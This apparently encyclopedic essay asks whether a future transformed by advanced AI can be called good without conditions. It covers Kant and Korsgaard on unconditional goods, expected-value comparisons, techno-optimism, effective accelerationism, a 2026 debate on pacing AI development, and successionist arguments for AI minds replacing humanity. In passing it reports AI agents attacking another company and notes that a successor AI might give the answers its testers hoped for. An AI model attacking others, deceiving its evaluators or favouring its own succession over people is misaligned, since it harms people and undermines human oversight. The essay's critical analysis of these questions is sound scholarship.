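# Can a future transformed by advanced AI be called good without conditions?

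## What it means to call a transformed future good without conditions

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may change work, health, political power and perhaps human nature more than any earlier technology did. A *transformed future* is a world in which it has done so. Many accounts of such a world involve *superintelligence*, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. People disagree about how likely a transformed future is to be good. They also disagree, less visibly, about what would make it good, and the two disagreements are easy to confuse.

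In one possible future transformed by AI, medicine has cured nearly all disease. Nobody has to work for food or housing, though some people still do. Machines outdo every human scientist, lawyer and engineer. Many people would call this world good from that description alone, even though it leaves out who controls the machines, how people treat one another, what they do all day, and how many died during the transition. Someone who calls the world good *without conditions* claims that at least some of these missing facts don't affect whether it is good. Which facts those are depends on what the speaker means by "without conditions".

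*Two distinctions in goodness* (Korsgaard 1996, first published in 1983) separates three things that moral philosophers evaluate: the rightness or justice of actions, policies and institutions; the moral worth of characters and deeds; and the goodness of ends, lives and states of affairs, which "marks a thing out as worthy of choice". Calling a future good is a judgment of the third kind. It does not settle whether the people who built that future acted justly, since a company could wrong a great many people and still leave behind a world worth choosing.

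### Unconditional goods in Kant and Korsgaard

The strictest sense of the phrase comes from Immanuel Kant, who claims in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that nothing in the world, or even outside it, is "good without limitation" except a good will. An older English translation, *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals*, has the more familiar wording "good, without qualification". McCarty (2015), in *About the Groundwork*, illustrates the idea with a drug, which is good but not in an excessive dose, so its goodness depends on something outside it. A thing that is good without limitation could not turn bad in any circumstances. McCarty describes the will as our general ability to make things happen intentionally, and a good will as that ability guided by moral thought.

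The goods that fail Kant's test are much the same as those in the world described above. They include understanding, wit, judgment, power, wealth, honour, health and happiness. Kant grants that such things are desirable, but each can do harm when the will behind it is bad. A cool head makes a villain more dangerous and more repellent. Even unbroken welfare gives an impartial spectator no satisfaction if the being who enjoys it shows no trace of a good will. A world with far more intelligence, health and riches has more conditional goods, and a Kantian will still want to know whether those who have them also have good wills.

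A Kantian can deny that the described world is good without limitation and still much prefer it to ours. Wood, in *The Good Will*, reads Kant as claiming that a good will keeps all its goodness even when bad things accompany it, whereas health or wealth can lose much of theirs or even become bad. Wood points out that Kant cannot mean that a good will is the only good thing, since he immediately lists others. Wood adds that Kant never says whether we should prefer, overall, a good will with bad results or a bad will with good ones.

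We can value something for its own sake even if it is good only under certain conditions. Korsgaard's classic paper argues for separating two distinctions. The distinction between ends and means concerns whether we value a thing for its own sake or for the sake of something else. The distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic goodness concerns whether a thing's value comes from the thing itself or from some other source. Korsgaard treats "intrinsic" here as equivalent to "unconditional". Happiness shows why the two distinctions must stay separate. As Langton (2007) explains in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, we always value happiness for its own sake, but on Kant's view it has value only when accompanied by a good will.

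Langton accepts the separation but amends the scheme. A man may value his wedding ring for its link with his marriage, rather than for itself or its effects, so there are ways of valuing things other than as means or ends. Penicillin was useful for millennia before anyone knew it, so usefulness is a way of having value as well as a way people value things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) reports a further dispute. Shelly Kagan has suggested that the pen Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation may be good for its own sake *because* of its history, which is a relation to something outside it. One could reply that whatever is good for its own sake is good only because of its intrinsic properties, in which case the older, simpler vocabulary would still be adequate.

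Suppose everyone in the described world enjoys every day and values it as an end, wanting nothing further from it. The value of those days may still depend on something else. Langton finds three possible links between happiness and the good will: happiness might help people do their duty, good people might deserve it, or their choosing it might make it good. She takes desert to be Kant's main answer, while Korsgaard favours choice. If desert is the condition, then happiness that machines provide to cruel people is not good at all. If choice is the condition, the doubtful case is contentment that machines produce by adjusting the brains of people who never chose it.

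In *Aristotle and Kant on the Source of Value*, Korsgaard (1986) presents Kant's view as a chain of justification. A means is good if its end is good, an end that morality does not demand is good if it contributes to happiness, and happiness is good given a good will, where the chain stops. On her reading, Aristotle's chain stops at contemplation, the exercise of understanding for its own sake. To show why, she imagines a world close to the one above, in which laws have ended poverty and injustice, medical science keeps everyone healthy, and people have a lot of leisure. Healing could not make life there worth choosing, because if the doctor's life were the only good life, success at medicine would leave everyone well but with nothing to live for. Aristotle thinks amusement would not be enough either. People would still need to keep promises and drink in moderation, but no one would choose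 to be born for that. The example challenges anyone who can list only the evils a transformed future removes when asked what is good about it, though it does not prove that such a world would be empty.

G. E. Moore found unconditional goodness in more places than Kant did. He proposed testing a thing's intrinsic value by imagining it in complete isolation, and he thought the enjoyment of beauty was intrinsically good. McCarty replies on Kant's behalf that "good" is a concept for guiding action and that beauty belongs to a different stance towards the world, but this seems to narrow the question more than it answers Moore. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a difficulty with using unconditional goodness to rank worlds. Kant gives every rational being an absolute and apparently infinite worth. If that worth measured how good a world is, our world would already be the best possible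 simply because it has people in it, and Kant rejected that conclusion. The entry infers that he was writing about how we ought to treat rational beings.

Korsgaard (2025) argues in *Natural History of the Good* that everything good must be good *for someone*. If she is right, nobody can call a future good in Moore's isolated way, without saying whom it is good for. But what is good for someone can still look bad from outside. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a villain's health is good for the villain, yet one might deny that it is a good thing that he is healthy.

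### Four readings of "without conditions"

In ordinary argument, people who call a future unconditionally good are seldom thinking of Kant. They could mean at least four things. The grouping below is a working one for this question, not an established classification.

A transformed future is *good in every form* if it is good whatever shape the transformed world takes, whether it has one government or two hundred, and whether human bodies are rebuilt or left as they are. It is *good by every standard* if it is good on every reasonable view of what matters, so that a utilitarian, a Kantian and a religious traditionalist could all approve. It is *good at any risk* if it is worth pursuing whatever the odds of disaster and whatever the route. It is *good in itself* if its value depends on nothing outside it, which is the reading closest to Kant and Moore.

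The claim that a transformed future is good without conditions can be true in one sense and false in another. Someone who thinks that only pleasure matters might argue that pleasure would be plentiful under any arrangement a transformed world settled into, including dictatorship. She would then consider the future good in every form it could take, but it would not be good by every standard, because anyone who cares about self-government would reject the dictatorship.

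Perhaps every reasonable moral view approves of the described world when it has free elections and widely shared wealth. That arrangement would then be good by every standard. But this approval does not extend to the version in which one family owns the machines, so it does not make the transformed future good in every form.

A person might also call a transformed future good at any risk without thinking it good in itself. He might be certain that, without advanced AI, a war or a plague will soon end civilisation, and think that AI could do nothing worse. He would then prefer any chance of a transformed future to none, but he might value that future only as a rescue.

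Conversely, a philosopher may hold that a world full of close friendships is good in itself, whatever came before it and whatever surrounds it. She can still refuse to risk several billion lives to reach it.

### Judging an outcome and judging a gamble

A philosopher can consistently call a transformed future a good outcome and turn down the gamble of pursuing it. A patient who recovers fully from an operation has had a good outcome, but whether she was wise to consent depends on how many such patients die during surgery and how she would have fared without it. Unlike someone already living in the transformed future, who could judge it as an outcome, people today have to judge the gamble.

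Losing the gamble would mean an *existential catastrophe*, which is human extinction or another permanent loss of most of the future's potential value. The second kind could happen without any deaths, through *lock-in*, a state in which nobody can any longer change the institutions, the values or the holders of power. Lock-in is not always bad (a permanent end to slavery would be a good form of it), but it removes the chance to correct mistakes. Locking in a merely mediocre world could lose most of the value that later generations might have created.

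The usual way to give a gamble a single value is to calculate its *expected value* by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Some other decision rules give extra weight to the worst case.

The formula takes the values as given, but they depend partly on who counts. On a *person-affecting view*, an outcome is better or worse only through its effects on particular people, here those already alive. On an *impersonal view*, possible future people count too, even if our choices determine whether they exist. If everyone now living had a long and contented life and no children followed, nobody would have lost anything on the person-affecting view, but on an impersonal view this may be the largest loss in history. Korsgaard's thesis that all goodness is goodness for someone does not obviously decide between the views, since that someone could be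 a person not yet born.

How a future comes about can matter as well as what it is like. In *Better Futures*, a series of essays from the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill (2025) explicitly leaves aside whether a great future has to come about through a just or legitimate process. Anyone who thinks that it does must either include such a process among the values being summed or treat it as a limit on what the sum can justify.

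### Comparing an optimist with a pessimist

Three people are considering whether to go ahead with a transformation. For simplicity, they assume it can only end in flourishing or catastrophe. They all score catastrophe at −100 and the world continuing without the transformation at 0.

| | Chance of flourishing | Value of flourishing | Chance of catastrophe | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | +100 | 10% | 90 − 10 = +80 |
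| B | 90% | +5 | 10% | 4.5 − 10 = −5.5 |
| C | 40% | +100 | 60% | 40 − 60 = −20 |

A goes ahead, and B and C refuse. B and C seem to agree, with C the more opposed, but they would respond differently to evidence about risk. C puts the chance of catastrophe at 60% and would go ahead if it fell below 50%. Good evidence for A's estimate of 10% would raise C's expected value to +80. The same evidence would not change B's decision, because B already accepts that estimate. To persuade B, A has to argue about value, since at 10% B would go ahead if flourishing were worth a little over 11. B would go ahead on evidence about risk alone only if it put the chance of catastrophe below about 4.8%, which is lower than even A believes.

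The comparison works because all three use the same baseline. If they had set zero at catastrophe instead, every score would rise by 100, and the gamble would be worth 180 to A, 94.5 to B and 80 to C. All three numbers would be positive, but carrying on without the transformation would score 100, so B and C would still refuse by the same margins. An optimist who counts from extinction and a pessimist who counts from the present will misunderstand each other if they compare their numbers directly.

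To be comparable, overall judgments of the future also have to cover the same range of cases. An optimist may average only over futures in which people keep control of AI, and a pessimist only over futures in which they lose it. The two could agree about every case and still reach opposite conclusions.

MacAskill's essays use separate terms for odds and value. *Surviving* is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and *Flourishing* is the expected value of the future if we do avoid it. For illustration, he sets Surviving at 80% and Flourishing at 10% of the best feasible future, which he describes as close to his own views. Together these give an expected value of 8% of the best feasible future. Removing all the risk would raise that to 10%, a gain of 2 points. Making the surviving futures as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, which is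 36 times as much. Raising Flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would add as much as removing all the risk.

The factor of 36 depends on the 10% estimate for Flourishing. If Flourishing were 90% and Surviving stayed at 80%, removing the risk would be worth 18% and improving the futures in which we survive would be worth 8%, so the priority would reverse. MacAskill's scale runs from a nearly worthless future to the best feasible one (he and his co-author Fin Moorhouse call a future with at least 90% of the best feasible value a *eutopia*). He allows that a future could be wonderful by present standards and still be very low on this scale, so his 10% is not a forecast of misery. It also can't be compared directly with B's +5, which is measured from a different zero.

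The probability of extinction and the value of the future if we survive are not independent. MacAskill, who credits the point to Trammell, notes that a world that needs saving from extinction is more likely than others to be badly coordinated or fragile, and so likely to have a worse future even if it survives. Someone who learns that the risk is high therefore has some reason to lower their estimate of that future's value.

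People in the actual debate are harder to place than A, B and C. Techno-optimists hold that technology plays a key part in making good prevail over bad, so they treat its progress as good by default. Successionists hold that it could be a good outcome for AI minds to replace humanity. Others call a transformed future good only under certain conditions, for instance that people can control the systems they build and that power does not end up in a few hands. Still others think people would lose something that matters even if the transformation went entirely to plan, which makes them closer to B than to C.

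## The case that technological progress is good by default

People who call technological progress good "by default" may mean one of three things. The weakest claim is that we should presume a new technology is good until someone shows otherwise, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to stop it. A stronger claim is that progress tends to make life better, despite exceptions and setbacks. The strongest is that progress guarantees a better world. Techno-optimists often switch between these claims without saying so, though evidence for one may barely support another. For example, a long fall in child deaths is evidence that progress tends to make life better, but it can't establish that progress guarantees a better world.

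### Andreessen's manifesto

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, makes the case forcefully in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He argues that economic growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Because rich countries are losing population and the use of resources has sharp limits, only technology can keep growth going forever. He also believes that "everything good is downstream of growth", so in his view everything good depends on technology.

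Technology lets people produce more with less, which lowers prices, and a lower price works like a pay rise for everyone who buys the product. If intelligence and energy become cheap enough, Andreessen expects physical goods to cost no more than pencils. He expects there to still be work, because human wants are endless and people will move on to satisfying new ones. He also thinks most of the gains go to people other than the inventors, citing the economist William Nordhaus, who found that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of its economic value.

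Andreessen supports this with a list of problems and the inventions that solved them, such as electric light for darkness and vaccines for pandemics. He concludes that there is no material problem "that cannot be solved with more technology". A list of solved problems can't establish that, because it leaves out the unsolved ones. A problem that technology can solve may also cause harm before anyone solves it.

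He regards AI as "a universal problem solver" that could prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. He concludes that any slowing of AI will cause deaths, and that deaths are "a form of murder" if AI would have prevented them but was stopped from being built.

Part of Andreessen's argument is hard to dispute. If a delay moves a cure from 2030 to 2032, some patients will die who would otherwise have lived, and their deaths matter even though nobody can say in advance who they are. But murder ordinarily requires an intention to kill, and a legislator who slows AI down is usually trying to keep people alive. Andreessen also counts only the deaths that delay would cause. Fortune (2023) asked in reply who was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine, and what about the lives that AI could end. The first question has lost some force since then, because the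 general-purpose models that people now want to slow also do mathematics and science, but the second is as strong as it was. A delay that leads to some deaths could save more lives by preventing a disaster, and whether it would depends on probabilities that Andreessen does not estimate.

VentureBeat took him to mean that progress powered by free markets will "invariably" improve society. Parts of the manifesto support that reading, such as his claim that the "techno-capital machine" of markets and innovation never ends and "spirals continuously upward". Elsewhere he denies being a utopian, says he takes people as they are, and quotes the physicist David Deutsch's remark that the future is "open, not predetermined", which means it could go badly. Most of the text fits a weaker claim, that progress strongly tends to improve society provided that people keep building and governments leave markets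 free. In an essay a few months earlier, as Fortune (2023) reported, he wanted AI companies to be free to build as fast and aggressively as they wished, but did not want them to design rules that only wealthy companies could meet.

Of the four readings of "without conditions", *good at any risk* is the closest to Andreessen's view. He lists "existential risk" among the names of a six-decade "demoralization campaign", and he calls the Precautionary Principle, which favours avoiding risk over acting, "deeply immoral". However, he expects "not Utopia, but also not Apocalypse", and his manifesto gives no argument for going ahead if an apocalypse is likely.

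Andreessen rejects *good in every form*. He says a universal basic income would turn people into "zoo animals to be farmed by the ...", and he counts among his enemies Nietzsche's Last Man, a future human who is comfortable, careful and incapable of longing. If machines did all the work and the state handed out the proceeds, he would consider the result a failure, however rich everyone was. He wavers on *good by every standard*. He says that abundance leaves people free to choose their own religion, politics and way of life, which ought to appeal to people with very different values, but he also says that resentment has given his opponents "mistaken values". He mostly treats technology as a way to improve lives rather than as *good in itself*, though he clearly loves trains, skyscrapers and microchips for their own sake too.

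### What effective accelerationism promises people

Andreessen ends with a list of "patron saints", and the first two are the Twitter accounts of Beff Jezos and Bayeslord, the pseudonymous founders of effective accelerationism, or e/acc. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, Jezos announced e/acc in May 2022, and Forbes later revealed that he was Guillaume Verdon. The name is a jab at effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good and has long worried about AI. According to 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead*, Andreessen formalized a position that was already popular among tech executives and accounts like these.

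*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, by the movement's founders, begins with physics. It argues that matter tends to arrange itself to capture energy and use it up, that life spread because it does this well, and that intelligence helps living things find resources. It describes companies and states as larger organisms that also compete for resources, and capitalism as a form of intelligence because it directs resources to those that are useful to civilisation.

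The founders then borrow a theorem from the biologist Ronald Fisher. In their version, the average fitness of a population changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness, so more variety means faster adaptation. They argue that regulators reduce variety, relying on simple models of a system too complex for anyone to predict. The founders would let the free market determine what a new technology is good for.

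The e/acc founders say very little about human benefit. By "utility" they mostly mean usefulness for the growth of civilisation, and fitness in Fisher's sense is success at reproducing, which a drug-resistant germ also has. To conclude that growth will bring a good future for people, one must also assume that whatever helps civilisation grow helps the people living in it. Andreessen argues for something like this when he writes about prices and wages. The e/acc founders don't, and they profess "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", so the growth they want need not be growth for humans.

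They also want to follow the "will of the universe". A commenter on the notes replied with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a middle-aged woman's cancer because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the ecosystem. The story illustrates that even if physics favours an outcome, someone still has to show that it is good.

e/acc's founders speak of having "faith" in adaptation, but they describe it as a tendency that people can help or hinder. They warn that holding civilisation in a static equilibrium would be a recipe for catastrophic failure, and nobody would need to accelerate something that was certain to happen. Many of e/acc's supporters probably just like new technology and expect it to make lives longer and better. The New Atlantis quotes an anonymous post that urges readers to build something difficult, whether a family, a startup or a spaceship, for those who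 come next.

### How progress is supposed to correct its own mistakes

Few techno-optimists deny that technology causes harm. Their confidence depends on an inventive society's ability to notice the harm and deal with it, which is probably the strongest part of their case.

E/acc's supporters rely most on the argument from trial and error. Nobody can foresee everything a technology will do, so people have to use it, keep what works and drop what doesn't. Fisher's theorem helps to show where this stops working. Variety improves a population because the failures die out while the others survive. When a thousand companies try a thousand designs, a bad design may ruin one company and teach the rest something, but a failure that reached everybody would leave nobody to learn from it.

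Markets give people a reason to act on what they learn. A seller whose product disappoints must improve it or leave the market, and Andreessen points out that this works even when sellers care only about themselves. It works less well when a product harms people who never bought it, because they can't respond by taking their business elsewhere. They need courts or laws that make the seller pay, and the seller must have enough money to do so. A large company could compensate the victims of a cyberattack, but no company could do that after a catastrophe that killed millions.

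Growth also produces the wealth that pays for protection. Andreessen says that markets fund basic research, welfare and national defence, and that advanced societies improve the natural environment while stagnant ones ruin it. His example of ruin is the Aral Sea under the Soviet Union. Growth can protect a country this way only if it comes before the danger, because the country has to earn the money before spending it on safety.

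Finally, new technology can repair the damage done by old technology. Andreessen's favourite example is nuclear fission, which he thinks could supply almost unlimited energy without emissions. But repair is possible only if the damage builds up slowly enough for someone to invent a remedy, and it can't help people the older technology has already killed.

All of these mechanisms need time and a society that survives its mistakes. Markets also need competition. Even in a society that survived, they could stop correcting errors if one company owned the most capable machines and had no rivals left.

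### Is e/acc a mood without a framework?

Some of e/acc's critics want much the same future. The New Atlantis traces the progress movement to a 2019 article by the economist Tyler Cowen and the entrepreneur Patrick Collison, who called for a new study of how technology, science and institutions raise living standards. Critics inside that movement enjoy e/acc's boldness but find little in it beyond memes and a mood. They argue that anyone who wants to build an abundant future has to answer hard questions about risk, safety and governance, not least because a public that already fears technology will never accept a careless approach. They also see safety as part of progress. In their view, not dying in a catastrophe is one of the best things an advanced society can offer, and people have to achieve it through engineering and government, like other kinds of progress.

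E/acc's defenders reply that they do care about safety. The New Atlantis reports that both founders have repeatedly supported work on aligning AI with human welfare, which Bayeslord called valuable "reliability engineering". They oppose letting fear guide innovation, and would like more people to work on new technology and make concrete plans for it. The New Atlantis relates this wish to the investor Peter Thiel's distinction between definite optimists, who plan and work for a better future, and indefinite optimists, who expect one without knowing how it will come about. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* treats the physics notes as a foundation for the movement and argues that the world needs a strong dose of libertarianism, while admitting to a more moderate stance in practice.

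These replies answer the charge of indifference to safety better than the charge of having no framework. If alignment is reliability engineering, someone must decide how reliable a system has to be before release and what happens when it falls short. The founders believe no central authority could know enough to decide, which leaves the matter to each developer. That belief is also hard to reconcile with definite optimism, which requires a plan. Perhaps individuals can plan their own projects without anyone planning the whole, but then nobody has a plan for dangers that arise from many projects together.

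### Danaher's premises, and five objections

Danaher's *Techno-Optimism* supplies much of the structure that popular versions of the argument lack. He says a techno-optimist must believe that good prevails with technology's help, not just that technology improves things. A bad world in which everyone got one extra ice cream a week would be better but still bad. He uses "technology" to mean everything a society invents and makes, not just particular gadgets. An optimist may be judging the present, the future or both.

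Danaher sets out three illustrative forms of the view, and allows that people can mix them:

| | How far good prevails | How sure the optimist is | What technology contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | By a long way | Certain | Necessary and sufficient |
| Moderate | By a moderate distance | More likely than not | Important |
| Weak | Marginally | Possible | Important, but neither decisive nor sufficient |

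Andreessen makes the strongest kind of claim about how far good will prevail, and often about how certain that is. But his argument depends on free markets as well as inventions, so even he does not treat technology as sufficient by itself.

According to Danaher, any argument for techno-optimism needs four premises. The *facts* premise describes how things are or will be, and the *values* premise gives the criteria for judging them. The *evaluation* premise states that good probably prevails by those criteria, and the *technology* premise states that technology probably plays a key role in this. Suppose that AI will cure most diseases (a fact) and that long, healthy lives are good (a value). This doesn't show that good prevails, because the world might still be terrible in other ways. An optimist has to survey the rest of the facts before concluding that it does.

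Danaher then considers five critiques. One of them, the values critique, disputes what counts as good. Someone who prizes a simple life, for example, may not see more income and more choice as an improvement. Danaher recommends replying with "pluralistic overwhelm", which means arguing that things are good and improving on every one of a long list of values, such as health, education and wealth. Steven Pinker argues this way about the past. The critic must then either agree that things are good and improving or deny that anything has value. This seems too quick, because a critic could also name a value missing from the list, or hold that one loss outweighs many gains. The strategy tries to show that a future is good by every standard, and it can succeed only if the list has no serious gaps.

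According to the treadmill critique, people get used to improvements and soon want more. Nicholas Agar uses it against the hope that technology will make us radically happier. Danaher answers that habituation mainly affects how satisfied people feel, and that someone who lives to 150 is better off than someone who lives to 70, even if everyone has come to expect 150. Technology might also raise the level of happiness to which people return, as David Pearce has proposed. The point about long lives is good, but it won't persuade anyone who thinks that only satisfaction matters.

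According to the unsustainability critique, growth will exhaust the resources it depends on. Optimists answer with examples like the aluminium drinks can, which weighed 85 grams in the 1950s and 12.75 grams by 2011. Critics reply that total use matters more than the amount per can. If people bought seven times as many cans, they would use more aluminium than before. Danaher suggests that optimism need not depend on conventional economic growth, that growth can come from new ideas without relying on any particular resource, and that other planets have resources too. A broader version of the critique is based on entropy, the tendency towards disorder that should eventually leave the universe lifeless. Danaher's only reply to this is a possibility: some speculative theories allow for new universes, and a very advanced civilisation might find a way into one.

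Danaher largely concedes the insufficiency critique, that technology alone can't make good prevail because people can use it for harm, as they can a nuclear bomb. A society also needs institutions that generate ideas, select among them and turn them into working things. Markets favour profitable ideas, democracies favour what majorities prefer, science favours replicable results, and legal systems favour what fits the rules. None of them selects specifically for ideas that make good prevail over bad. This concession weakens Andreessen's case more than the other critiques do, because he trusts the market to do most of the selecting.

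Danaher thinks the most significant critique of techno-optimism is that it is irrational. According to this critique, nobody can predict technology more than a few years ahead, so confidence about the distant future resembles religious faith. Michael Keary similarly criticizes climate models for assuming smooth technological growth, when past growth was uneven and owed a good deal to luck. Danaher replies that people can aim to preserve what is already good without counting on unknown inventions, and that the same unpredictability undermines pessimism too. The reply about pessimism doesn't apply to people who merely urge caution, because they only need to think a disaster is likely enough to prepare for.

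Danaher's own modest version rests on people's ability to influence what happens. It draws on the philosopher Lisa Bortolotti and on psychological studies of couples and of patients with HIV or breast cancer, in which people who believed they could influence their situation tended to do better. Danaher extends this idea to humanity. He argues that we can reasonably believe technology may help good prevail, and that whether it does depends partly on our collective choices. Because believing we can succeed makes us more likely to act in ways that bring success, he concludes that we should cultivate the belief and act on it.

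The weakest step in the argument is the one from belief to success. Hope may lead patients to look after themselves better, but it might also lead engineers to skip a safety test, and studies of patients can't show how a whole society would behave. Danaher does reject the belief that all will be well whatever we do. His modest techno-optimism depends on people choosing good goals and building good institutions, so he doesn't claim that the future is good without conditions. His view is compatible with building AI quickly or slowly.

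### Proponents since September 2026

How fast to develop AI became a public dispute on 12 September 2026, when Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called on the leading developers to "pace" their work. According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, he cited early signs of AI improving itself and the attack by OpenAI's AI agents on another company, Hugging Face. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed with him.

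Much of the opposition attacked the people calling for caution. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, collected more than 10,000 tweets and sorted the posts of dozens of accounts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult". Johnston, himself a critic of the backlash, concludes that accounts tied to a16z, industry groups and the White House generated a large part of it, though commentators with no known industry ties also posted heavily. He searched by keyword for these attacks, so we can't tell from his collection how common they were among opponents of a slowdown. Another critic describes personal attacks as the opposition's main strategy in the October newsletter *AI #189*.

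David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down, according to The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action*. He wrote that their companies lead frontier AI development, so they can slow it without any new law. He argued that they already have good commercial reasons to do so, because unpredictable models do badly in the market and a damaging cyberattack would expose their makers to huge liability. If they demanded regulation as a condition of slowing down, he would take it as a bid to write rules in their own favour. He added that China was very unlikely to join a global agreement.

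This position differs considerably from Andreessen's manifesto, which a16z was still promoting in January 2026, when it reissued a conversation about it between Horowitz and Andreessen (2023). The manifesto treats any deceleration as a form of murder. By that standard, a company that slows down by choice is as guilty as one that slows down under orders. Sacks objects only to compulsion, and he trusts market discipline to produce enough caution. Market discipline can do that only if companies fear an accident more than they fear losing ground to a rival who doesn't slow down.

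Other supporters of rapid progress now argue for pacing for their own reasons. Rao's *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (2026) uses the slogan "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", which makes sense if accidents and the bans that follow them would delay progress more than care does. Microsoft's Satya Nadella backed "deliberate pacing" and also wanted to speed up the spread of AI's benefits. According to Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?*, Altman said that pacing does not mean stopping. Amodei shares some of the optimists' reasons. In a second essay, quoted in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because of its great benefits. President Trump rejected any significant slowdown, but his reason was the American lead over China, which concerns who should reach advanced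 AI first.

The political scientist Majid Rafizadeh, writing in Arab News in October, suggests more tentatively that a superintelligence might turn out cooperative and kind because, unlike humans, it would not have evolved under scarcity and tribal conflict. He accepts that catastrophe is also possible. His main evidence is that the most intelligent people we meet tend to be among the kindest. But he says he is not using "intelligence" in the usual sense, and if his sense already includes seeing other people's point of view, the link to kindness follows largely from his definition.

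## The case that successor minds would make the future good without us

Most techno-optimists expect people to be around to enjoy what technology brings, but successionists think the future could be good without people. If AI minds replaced humanity and had lives at least as worthwhile as ours, human extinction would not necessarily mean losing most of the future's value.

Some of the best-known statements of this view are second-hand. In April 2026, while suing OpenAI, Elon Musk told a court that Google co-founder Larry Page had called him a "specieist" in 2015, meaning someone who favours humans over the digital life of the future. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Musk said OpenAI exists because of this insult. Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'*, drawing on Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, dates the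 quarrel to 2013 and reports that Page asked why it would matter if machines surpassed humans in intelligence. According to Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), Page thinks superintelligent AI is "just the next step in evolution" and has reportedly called efforts to protect human consciousness "sentimental nonsense".

Others have defended succession openly. Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, thinks we should not resist it. Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* describes a Wall Street Journal essay by David A. Price in which Sutton is one of the "cheerful apocalyptics". In extracts from the essay in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, Sutton compares AIs to children and asks whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who does the wrong thing. When Price asked whether he would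 be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, Sutton replied that he doesn't think there is "anything sacred about human DNA".

Guillaume Verdon, the co-founder of effective accelerationism, argues that anyone who wants more intelligence in the universe should not stay "perpetually anchored to the human form" (quoted in Hendrycks 2026, *Suicidal Compassion*). That follows if more intelligence is the goal, but Verdon still has to explain why it should be. Kant counted understanding among the goods that can turn bad, and a universe full of brilliant minds would not be good if those minds were cruel.

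Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI research firm, is more selective. He wants humanity to create a "worthy successor", which TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* describes as an entity more capable and intelligent than we are. In *A State-Space of Positive Posthuman Futures*, the notes to one of his interviews, he asks which posthuman intelligences "deserve to steer the future", so an AI does not qualify just by winning. The idea has a following, and Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* describes an invitation-only symposium on it, where Faggella called a former congressman brave for coming to argue that AI should remain a tool.

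Faggella's condition that a successor be "worthy" is useful only if people can apply it before they hand over power. They would have to judge a mind more capable than their own, which might have learned to give the answers they hoped for. Anyone who accepts the condition therefore has a reason to keep control of AI until there is a way to test for worthiness.

Successionists argue that moral worth does not depend on species, that digital minds could be happier and more numerous than we are, and that succession will happen anyway. They combine these arguments, which are easier to assess separately.

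### Does moral worth depend on species?

People usually make the charge of speciesism on behalf of animals. They argue that if a pig and a person feel the same pain, it is prejudice to count the pig's pain for less just because it is a pig. The argument for AI has the same form. A being's moral worth depends on what it can feel, want or understand, so two minds with the same capacities matter equally, whether they run on cells or silicon.

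Many opponents of succession could accept this. In Isaacson's account, as Fox Business relates it, Musk told Page that human consciousness was a precious flicker of light in the universe that nobody should snuff out. If consciousness itself is what matters, a machine could in principle have it too, and he and Page disagreed partly about whether machines would have it.

The principle leaves that question open. An AI might prove theorems and write movingly about grief while feeling nothing. Even a conscious AI might care about nothing worthwhile, and fill a galaxy with copies of itself doing pointless calculations.

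Even a conscious AI with admirable values would have no claim to replace anyone. If species makes no difference to moral worth, then killing eight billion people to make room for such AIs is as bad as destroying eight billion such AIs to make room for people. To justify replacement, a successionist has to add that the AIs would be worth more than people. If the reason is that they are more intelligent, then more intelligent people would also be worth more than everyone else, which seems inconsistent with the successionist's initial objection to prejudice.

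### Happier and more numerous minds

Another reason to rank successors above us is that their lives could contain more happiness. People could copy digital minds as they copy software, and might be able to design them to enjoy life more than humans do. Whether this makes a future without us better depends on how we count happiness.

The figures below are invented. They are based on the assumptions that the available resources could support a trillion digital minds and that humans would use 1% of those resources if they stayed. A welfare score of 0 means a life that is neither good nor bad for the one living it.

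| Future | Humans | Digital minds | Total welfare (billions) | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans alone | 10 billion at 60 | None | 600 | 60 |
| Crowded succession | None | 1,000 billion at 1 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Happy succession | None | 1,000 billion at 100 | 100,000 | 100 |
| Shared world | 10 billion at 60 | 990 billion at 100 | 99,600 | 99.6 |

Someone who judges futures by total welfare prefers the crowded succession to humans alone, although every life in it is barely worth living, while someone who judges by average welfare prefers humans alone. Both rank the happy succession first. On a person-affecting view, the digital minds would lose nothing by never existing, so their happiness gives no reason to create them, and replacing people against their will harms the only people who count.

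The shared world falls short of the happy succession by only 0.4% on both the total and the average. So the argument supports creating digital minds much more strongly than it supports doing without humans. Hendrycks mentions a similar idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who suggests reserving a sliver of the future for humanity.

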